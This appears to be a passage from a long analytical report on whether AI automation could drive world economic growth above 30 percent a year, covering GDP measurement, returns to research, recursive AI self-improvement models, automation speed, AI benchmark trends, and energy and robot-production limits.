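GDP can still be wrong for other reasons. Statisticians may be slow to include new products, as they were with electric cars, or may misjudge improvements in quality. They may also miss a short burst of growth if they collect data too rarely. GDP also largely leaves out free services, such as Wikipedia and internet search.

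AI could widen this last gap. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a digital product can help people enormously and still cost almost nothing once it is plentiful. Moll and Imas likewise expect GDP to miss some of what people gain from AI. For example, a free AI tutor could greatly improve a child's education yet add less to GDP than a paid human tutor who taught the child badly.

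So far, free goods seem to have made only a small difference to growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2017 study by Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik, who found that including free content would have raised American growth, which averaged about 2.5 percent a year between 1995 and 2014, by about 0.03 percentage points a year. Work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in 2019, which covered services such as Facebook, suggests a larger effect of a few tenths of a point. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that free goods add at most about a tenth to measured growth. If that proportion held during an AI boom, true growth of 33 percent would be measured as 30 percent.

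Erdil and Besiroglu think measurement errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth, mainly because statistical agencies would hardly overlook growth on this scale. Their budgets would probably rise with the economy, the agencies could use AI themselves, and governments would badly want to know what was happening. Early GDP estimates in the large rich economies have also not been consistently higher or lower than later ones.

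The reply is persuasive about ordinary errors, such as missing factories or late surveys. It is weaker on free goods and quality, because comparing early and late estimates of GDP can't reveal a mistake that both contain. The estimates for free goods also come from a period when the internet gave people information and entertainment, not the services of a doctor, lawyer or engineer.

Measurement errors could go in either direction. If statisticians overestimated the quality of new AI products, they could report growth of 30 percent when the true figure was lower. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore suggest that this uncertainty should lead people who are sure of explosive growth to lower their probability a little, and people who are sure it won't happen to raise theirs.

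They add that GDP matters only as a stand-in for more important changes. Energy use, chip production and military power could grow explosively while human preferences held GDP down. That is a good reason to watch those quantities too, but it doesn't make a year of 30 percent growth in GWP any more likely.

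## Whether automated research would keep growth accelerating

While people still do some of the work, bottlenecks limit how much output can rise. Once AI does all of it, whether growth keeps accelerating depends mostly on research. Full automation raises *r* + *d*, the combined return on research and other reinvestment, to about 1.32, and the 0.32 above 1 comes from research. Acceleration would stop if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI could add research effort.

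### Where the figure of 0.32 comes from

The estimate relies on data from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. Research productivity is the growth each researcher produces, so if a field keeps improving by 2 percent a year while its research staff doubles, its research productivity has halved.

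They found such declines everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, research effort had to rise almost 24-fold to keep corn and soybean yields growing at the same pace, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat. Across 15,000 American companies, research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year.

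The return to research is the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if TFP grew by 1.5 percent a year and research effort by 4.7 percent, the return would be 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu take this value from Bloom and colleagues' estimate that each 1 percent rise in American TFP has gone with a rise of about 3.1 percent in research effort.

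This method attributes all productivity growth to measured research. The true return is lower if some of the growth came from better schooling or from ideas developed abroad. Returns also differ greatly between fields. Chip density doubled about 20 times in 40 years, while research effort doubled only about four times. That is a return of roughly 5, although doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double its value.

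A brief comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether steady percentage growth is the right benchmark for judging whether ideas have become "harder" to find. A field that makes the same absolute gain every year is slowing in percentage terms, even if each gain takes no more work than the last. Percentages are still the right measure here, because explosive growth is defined by a percentage rate.

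The table shows how much the return matters in Erdil and Besiroglu's equations. It again assumes that doubling research effort immediately doubles the pace of progress, and the last two columns also assume that *d* is 1.

| Return to research | *d* needed for growth to accelerate | Years from 10% to 30% growth | Years from 3% to 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Above 0.84 | 48 | 217 |
| 0.32 | Above 0.68 | 28 | 124 |
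| 0.64 | Above 0.36 | 17 | 77 |

Even with a return of 0.64, growth starting at 3 percent would barely reach 30 percent by 2100, and only if full automation had already arrived. If growth started at 10 percent, even the lowest return would be enough to reach 30 percent by then, as long as automation came by about 2050.

The return could also fall as research uses up the easier ideas. If it fell toward zero while *d* stayed at 1, growth would level off instead of collapsing, because people could still reinvest in AI workers and machines. If *d* were 0.8, growth would begin to slow once the return dropped below 0.2. Either change would prevent explosive growth only if it came before growth reached 30 percent.

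### Two kinds of feedback

AI research can feed back on itself within AI software or through the whole economy. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that earlier technologies had similar loops. For example, better chips power better tools for designing chips. The software loop could be much faster because it doesn't have to wait for new hardware.

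Automating research is only part of the economic loop, the slower cycle of reinvestment behind the *r* + *d* condition. If people still did all the other work, *r* + *d* would stay near today's 0.62 and growth would not accelerate. In a review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2025) similarly conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

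### A network of research fields

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops in one model. Research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that it accelerates without limit, if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

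The exact form of this condition uses a matrix of how strongly each accumulable input speeds up the growth of every other. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the inputs together amplify their own growth, must exceed 1. In an economy with one kind of research and one kind of capital, this is the same condition as *r* + *d* > 1.

The calculation needs three inputs: labor's share of income, the returns to research in each field, and the share of tasks that AI automates. The estimates of those returns come from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of language models. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues report that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research does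 about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

The 13 percent figure is much lower than in the simpler economy with a single return of 0.32. There, automating a share *x* of labor's tasks raises *d* to 0.3 + 0.7*x*, so AI would have to take over 54 percent of them. The network's threshold is lower mainly because it includes chips and AI algorithms, where returns to research have been much higher than in the economy as a whole.

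Both calculations assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out lasting bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues consider them important, but show that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset them. They add that output could take many decades to explode in an economy just past the threshold. The 13 percent threshold therefore marks where growth would start to sustain its own acceleration, which could be long before growth reached 30 percent a year.

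Growth is much faster in a separate simulation, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. This simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, so it is better evidence that the software feedback loop could be powerful than that the economy would follow this path.

### How much each better model helps research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, focus on AI's own progress. They ask whether it could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. In their main calculation, it does so if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

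1. The return to AI research, which they put at about 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled.
2. The rise in research effort that comes from more capable AI, for which they have almost no direct evidence.
3. The rise in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

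The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been at most about 9 percent a point. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because they think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain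 itself but appears to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends on two uncertain choices. The first is averaging the gain over 16 points, which would hide any recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would average 17 to 19 percent a point, above the threshold. The second is using a return of 1, which is based on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But engineers do only part of AI research, so a fourfold gain for them would raise total research effort by less.

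### More AI researchers and more capable ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. Using a single score for both means treating many copies of a weak AI researcher as a substitute for a strong one.

For AI progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, the computing power AI needs for each task has to fall quickly, and the range of tasks it can do has to grow quickly. If AI only needs less computing power, the tasks it can't do hold research back. If it only learns more tasks, the same chips have to cover all of them, and each task gets less computing power.

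The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The capability return is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, divided by the product of (1 − *σ*) and the growth rate of research effort, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Each return must exceed 1.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI succeeds at in half its attempts. Tadepalli assumes that longer tasks account for a steadily shrinking share of research work. Under that assumption, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

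| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5- to 7.5-fold |
| Growth in research effort | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9- to 3.2-fold |
| Time for AI's task length to double | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Part of that growth due to software, not extra chips | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| Tail index (higher values mean fewer long tasks) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
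| Elasticity between research tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The central values give an efficiency return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, and a capability return of 3.45. The capability return would still be about 1.9 with Jones and Tonetti's lower elasticity of 0.3. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability, since it reflects the spread of weak and conflicting estimates. The share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest.

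Earlier studies of software research produced central estimates of its returns ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. All are well above the 0.32 estimated for the whole economy, so the difficulty of finding new ideas seems to have risen more slowly in software. But returns in software are close enough to 1 that a moderate slowdown could end the acceleration.

### Experiments, computing power and data

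AI researchers need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them, but Tadepalli's model leaves out the testing. If thinking and experiments depend on each other as baking and delivery did in the bakery example, even a thousandfold increase in thinking would only about double research output when the number of experiments is fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra thinking can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, the software loop can't go far without more chips. But the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, so this limit would rise as long as companies kept investing.

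The best evidence for a computing limit comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without later innovations. According to Tadepalli, those innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a gain of about 2.6-fold did not depend on training at larger scale. Counting only that smaller gain would lower Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found different algorithms.

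Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists training time and the shortage of computing power for experiments as the two main obstacles to such an explosion, though it concludes that software progress probably outpaces the growth in research effort needed to sustain it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI capability can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks toward zero. If training always took at least a month, progress could still be faster than exponential. This limit matters for the most extreme forecasts of AI progress but matters little for the 30 percent threshold, because an economy growing at that rate takes more than two years to double.

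Data could become scarce too. Removing poor text from a training set helps only once. AI might help produce other training data, such as practice problems for later models, but this is easiest when a computer can check the answers.

### What AI researchers have done so far

Mathematics meets that condition unusually well, and it has produced the clearest evidence that AI can do original research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. It also lists a computer-checked AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch.

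The evidence on AI research itself is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic found that, in April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. AI systems also generally optimize a piece of software better than people who have 8 to 40 hours to do it, but they often fail at complex debugging.

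A series of proofs shows that AI can add research effort, but the proofs don't measure the return to that effort. AI may be solving a large stock of problems that were already within its reach, after which progress would slow. Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar pattern plausible in AI research, where some improvements are tightly limited. For instance, if a program uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer can only double the program's speed.

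Laboratory research involves slower steps that AI can't easily remove. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test, AI that designed it instantly would cut the total time by only a fifth, though it might also propose drugs more likely to pass the tests.

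Studies reviewed in *Bridging Distant Ideas* suggest uneven gains in these fields. Natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but the range of topics has narrowed by nearly 5 percent. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so it may not explain the whole difference in output. In drug discovery, AI helps most with moderately novel drugs and at companies whose experts can weed out false leads. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, had a broader effect, drawing more basic research to proteins whose structure had been unknown.

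These limits also affect the network model. In that model, automating chip research contributes greatly to explosive growth. But chip research depends on making and testing physical chips, so replacing all the engineers who design them would not automate the whole field.

### From faster AI to a larger economy

AI can improve very quickly without much effect on GWP. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, larger investment and more efficient algorithms have together raised the effective computing power available for AI about tenfold a year, while the world economy has kept growing about 3 percent a year. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

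Slow adoption may explain part of the gap, but the gap could persist even if AI progress sped up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. If AI became far better at optimizing software but improved slowly at work that is messy or hard to check, the software loop would accelerate without a matching acceleration in output.

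If broad capabilities did keep up, the software loop could raise growth mainly by making digital workers cheaper. That could be enough for work done entirely on computers, but better software doesn't remove the cost of robots. If every AI worker needed a $100,000 robot, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give growth of only about 8 percent a year at a savings rate of 20 percent, even with free computing. That limit would hold until research or mass production made the robots cheaper.

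## How quickly automation would spread

Better software and cheaper robots can push growth past 30 percent only if businesses put them to work quickly. The same total gain in output could come as a few years of explosive growth or as several decades of merely fast growth. If automation multiplies output by a factor *F* over *T* years, growth averages at least 30 percent a year when

*T* ≤ ln *F* / ln 1.3.

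| Rise in output | Longest period that averages 30% a year | Average over 10 years | Average over 20 years | Average over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 7.9 years | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| 10-fold | 8.8 years | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| 100-fold | 17.6 years | 58% | 26% | 12% |

The 8-fold and 100-fold rises come from Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for bottlenecks, with 25 and 10 percent of tasks left to people. They think a 100-fold rise would probably be explosive unless it took much longer than a decade, which is consistent with the table. A smaller rise would have to happen much faster to be explosive. A tenfold rise over a full decade would bring growth to just under 30 percent a year, even with ordinary growth of 3 percent on top.

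These are averages, and the definition of explosive growth requires only one year above 30 percent. A slow transition could still include such a year if much of the gain came at once.

### How long the transition could take

Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth, though they think it unlikely to prevent it. Tasks may differ enormously in how much computing power and data AI needs to learn them. AI might then take over bookkeeping decades before plumbing, and the gains would arrive gradually. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would still average only 12 percent a year.

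They first reply that the transition is unlikely to last that long. The highest plausible estimate they found in detailed studies of AI progress is that training AI that can do everything would take about 10 billion times as much computation as training AI that noticeably affects the economy. They think an increase that large would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest.

The cited trends support this limit. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Better algorithms also halve the computation needed for a given result, every 9 months by one estimate and every 16 months by another. Together, these trends would close the gap in 19 years under the first estimate or 29 under the second, even if nobody spent more on training. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, which includes rising investment, closing the gap would take ten years.

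But a rise spread evenly over 30 to 40 years would be too slow to be explosive, because a 100-fold gain over 30 years averages 17 percent a year. The estimate also covers only the computing power needed to train AI. Businesses would still have to adopt AI and buy robots.

A lack of data could slow automation more than a lack of computing power. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns each task from data that people and machines produce by doing it. Data from one task can also help AI learn related ones, so automation can spread quickly through a group of closely related tasks while the rest of the economy still depends on people. If the model is right, rapid progress in automating programming is only weak evidence that nursing or construction will soon be automated.

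### Why growth might bunch at the end

Erdil and Besiroglu also reply that growth could become explosive even if the transition took more than 40 years, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

Suppose AI takes over an equal number of tasks each year for 40 years, and machines then do 100 times as much of each task as people did. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and that displaced workers don't move to other tasks. Output doubles in the first 20 years and rises 11-fold in the last four. Growth averages 12 percent a year over the whole period but exceeds 30 percent a year only in the final three.

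The result depends on AI taking over the same number of tasks every year. The table compares this with an economy in which AI takes over a tenth of the remaining tasks each year.

| Year | Human tasks left (equal number automated each year) | Growth over the next year | Human tasks left (a tenth of the remainder automated each year) | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3% | 100% | 11% |
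| 20 | 50% | 5% | 12% | 10% |
| 30 | 25% | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| 36 | 10% | 29% | 2% | 7% |
| 39 | 2.5% | About 250% | 1.6% | 7% |

The second economy is richer until the last year, but its growth never exceeds 11 percent. For growth to start at 30 percent, AI would have to take over about 23 percent of the remaining tasks each year, or 12 percent if all displaced workers could move to the tasks still left. Jones and Tonetti's two simulations begin at 1.7 percent and about 4 percent.

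Growth also stays below 30 percent in the first economy if people keep the last tenth of tasks. It then peaks at 23 percent.

Farboodi and colleagues give a reason to expect that people will keep doing some tasks for a long time. When the stock of capital is fixed in their model, the share of tasks done by people shrinks, but eventually at a slower and slower rate. For example, it might halve between years 10 and 20 and then take until year 40 to halve again. People keep these tasks because they do them more cheaply than AI, even though AI could do them. But when the economy can reinvest in more capital, growth in the model explodes at a finite date, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, though that date could be after 2100.

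Potlogea and Ho found that growth in the GATE simulation became explosive only around full automation under their pessimistic assumptions. But GATE leaves out the time businesses need to adopt new technology, and its automation percentages measure what AI can do, which may be well ahead of what it is actually doing.

Moll and Imas point out that if growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same level by the same date. For example, an economy that grew 3 percent a year for five years would have to average 24 percent a year for the next ten to become ten times as rich in 15 years. They give this as a reason to doubt forecasts of great wealth by 2041. If something fixed the end date, a slow start would make a late burst of growth more likely, but the economy may simply reach that level later.

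A late burst is therefore plausible but far from guaranteed. It is more likely if one advance, such as a robot with human dexterity, makes many of the remaining tasks cheap to automate at once, and less likely if each task needs its own data and equipment.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The best measurements of AI's progress come from software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the length of software and research tasks that AI could complete in half its attempts had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

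*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that by early 2026 the longest measured task length was about 12 hours, though the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), which included much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, AI could complete year-long projects by mid-2028.

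The trend is more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. Plausible errors could still make the lengths 2.3 times too high or too low. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

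AI is weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training AI for such work is harder because success is often ill-defined or takes months to confirm.

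AI also performs worse in real workplaces than benchmarks suggest. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the company's research tasks without human help.

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

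The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with the benchmark trend. The trend implied that by September AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. That is 133 times the length in OpenAI's own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length in Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is.

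Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on forecasts that treat the length of benchmark tasks AI can complete as the length of real work it can do. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months.

### Adoption, robots and the growth figures

AI companies should be among the fastest adopters, because their staff understand the technology and get new models first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy new systems.

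Full automation also requires AI to cost no more than human labor. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, far more than almost anyone earns in a day. That probably pays for many agents working at once, so it doesn't show that AI costs more than people for the same work. But the price of each finished task will affect adoption as much as the range of tasks AI can do.

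AI has had little measurable effect on the wider economy so far, according to both executives' reports about their own firms and Federal Reserve economists' figures for American productivity. World output is still growing at about its usual rate.

If the transition that Erdil and Besiroglu describe starts with AI's first noticeable effect on growth, it has barely begun. If that effect came in 2030 and their upper limit of 40 years were right, AI would be able to do everything by 2070.

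Robotics is the most likely cause of a longer delay. Erdil and Besiroglu give general-purpose robotics as a plausible example of work that AI might automate late. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025* reports that about 4.7 million industrial robots were in use in 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, the number would reach a billion in 62 years. If it doubled every two years, it would take about 15.

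Most of today's robots repeat a few movements in a controlled setting, so a billion more of them would not automate home repairs or nursing. Better AI could make robots far more useful, which would give companies a reason to build them much faster. But even if software could do every office job, full automation would still require robots that can do physical work.

### When full automation might become possible

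Surveys of AI researchers give very different dates for full automation depending on the wording of the question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

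An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests many respondents had no settled view. A year earlier, researchers had given dates of 2060 and 2164, so their forecasts were also changing fast.

Some recent estimates are much earlier. In a November 2026 debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. In 2025 he had expected AI to reach a narrower milestone, being able to do all remote work, around 2045. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI progress would accelerate so sharply that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

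Cotra (2026) describes an even faster possibility in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A METR investigation suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If such gains compound, Cotra writes, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation covers only AI itself, and the economy would still need time to build robots and reorganize around them.

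Converting a median date into a probability for 2100 requires an assumption about the years after that date. The simplest assumption is that, from the year of the forecast onward, full automation has the same chance each year of becoming possible if it isn't already.

| Forecast | Median date | Chance by 2070 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, every occupation | 2116 | 30% | 44% |
| Survey, every task | 2047 | 74% | 89% |
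| Erdil | 2040 | 89% | 97% |

The 2070 column matters because increasing returns would take nearly 30 years to raise growth from 10 percent to 30 percent. Full automation in 2095 would probably come too late for that to happen by 2100, although a late burst or the rapid production of digital workers could still bring a year of growth of 30 percent or more.

The 97 percent figure is too high, because the method assumes that every essential task eventually becomes cheap to automate. The survey behind the 44 percent figure was done before AI could do days of research work on its own, so that figure is probably too low.

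Averaging the two survey results gives 66 percent by 2100, and averaging that with Erdil's figure gives 82 percent. The second average gives Erdil's view as much weight as the views of thousands of researchers, which is defensible only because Erdil's is three years newer. A reasonable estimate is therefore about 70 percent by 2070 and about 80 percent by 2100, with a range of 60 to 95 percent for 2100. Much of the remaining doubt is about physical work.

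## Whether energy, land and machinery could grow fast enough

Replacing human labor could take billions of robots and chips, along with the mines, factories and power plants to supply them. Whether the economy could grow 30 percent a year depends more on how quickly all this could be built than on energy and land, which limit how large the economy could eventually become.

### How much room there is

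Erdil and Besiroglu put human energy use at 0.1 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth in one passage and 0.01 percent in another. The 0.01 percent figure is right. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 trillion watts, and incoming sunlight at about 5.47 million exajoules a year, some 8,600 times as much. The 0.1 percent figure relies on an estimate of energy use that is double the correct value and an estimate of sunlight that is a quarter of the correct value. The sunlight error probably came from multiplying the average sunlight per square meter of the Earth's surface by the area of the Earth's disk, which is a quarter of the surface area.

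The practical limit on growth in energy use is much lower than 8,600-fold. Solar panels in a sunny place yield very roughly 40 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. A hundredfold rise in energy use would take about 50 million square kilometers of panels, a third of the world's land. Nuclear power needs far less land, but it adds heat to what the planet already absorbs from the sun. At a hundred times today's energy use, this extra heat would be about 3.9 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

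Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million habitable square kilometers. Farms and pasture take up nearly half of the rest, but robot factories would need very little land. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometers) of factory space, not counting suppliers.

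The table shows how long 30 percent growth could last if energy and land use rose in step with output.

| Limit | Room for growth | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Built-up areas cover all habitable land | 67-fold | 16 |
| Energy use reaches 100 times today's level | 100-fold | 18 |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600-fold | 35 |

Output would rise only 14-fold in the first decade of 30 percent annual growth, so none of these limits would stop that growth. Output can also grow faster than energy use, as it has for decades. Energy use rose about 2.1 percent a year between 1964 and 2024.

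The limits set by the laws of physics are even further away. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computers on Earth could in principle run 10^17 simulated workers, more than ten million times the world's population. They think it very unlikely (a 1 to 10 percent chance) that such limits would prevent explosive growth.

Some resources would run short much sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. Output would take about a century to grow that much at 3.5 percent a year but 13 years at 30 percent, which would leave far less time to find substitutes.

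### How fast machines could make more machines

The most detailed estimates of speed come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all work, but that no other technology improves. He estimates how fast the economy could copy its own equipment, using US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others.

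Suppose an economy has only one industry. Each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of worn-out equipment, and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment to produce. If nobody consumes anything, 40 cents of every dollar is left to buy new equipment, so the stock grows by half each year. With many industries, the same calculation becomes

*x* = (*M* + *W* + *gC*)*x*,

where *x* lists the output of every industry. Per dollar of output, *M* is what each industry uses up, *W* is the equipment it has to replace, and *C* is the equipment it needs. The rate *g* that solves this equation with positive output in the industries that make up the economy is the fastest rate at which all of them can keep expanding together. The mathematician John von Neumann first worked out how to find it.

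The table converts Binder's results into annual growth rates. Each row adds one more obstacle to those above it.

| | Current operating hours | Round-the-clock work with realistic downtime | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 84% | 134% | 297% |
| Robots and computing cost money | 75% | 120% | 253% |
| Mining and drilling need twice as much equipment | 67% | 101% | 232% |
| Construction takes time | 57% | 80% | 159% |
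| People consume part of output | 26% | 38% | 77% |

Binder concludes that if AI fully automated the economy, resource constraints and construction delays could not hold growth to the few percent a year that most economists expect. That seems right, but growth would be only slightly above 30 percent once people consume part of what the economy makes.

Energy constraints could push growth below 30 percent a year. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. In the table's middle column, before delays and consumption, switching entirely to electricity would cut growth from 120 percent to 65 percent with nuclear power, or to 57 percent with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The table's third row assumes a much smaller loss. If delays and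 consumption lowered the 65 and 57 percent rates in the same proportion as in the table, growth would be 23 to 26 percent. In a discussion beneath the first post, Binder agreed that four hours of storage isn't enough.

In Binder's (2026) calculations, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing reduces growth in the middle column from 120 percent to 58 percent, before accounting for any of the later obstacles. He nevertheless writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that even an increase of this size would not slow growth significantly.

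These calculations leave out technical progress, which could easily restore the margin. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the automated economy change its production methods. It no longer needs offices, and it can return to older methods that used more workers and less machinery. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers but less equipment per ton of steel than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. Binder estimates that with such changes the economy could double every four to eight months if it reinvested everything. This estimate is less certain than the first because it depends on rough guesses about how far companies could cut their equipment.

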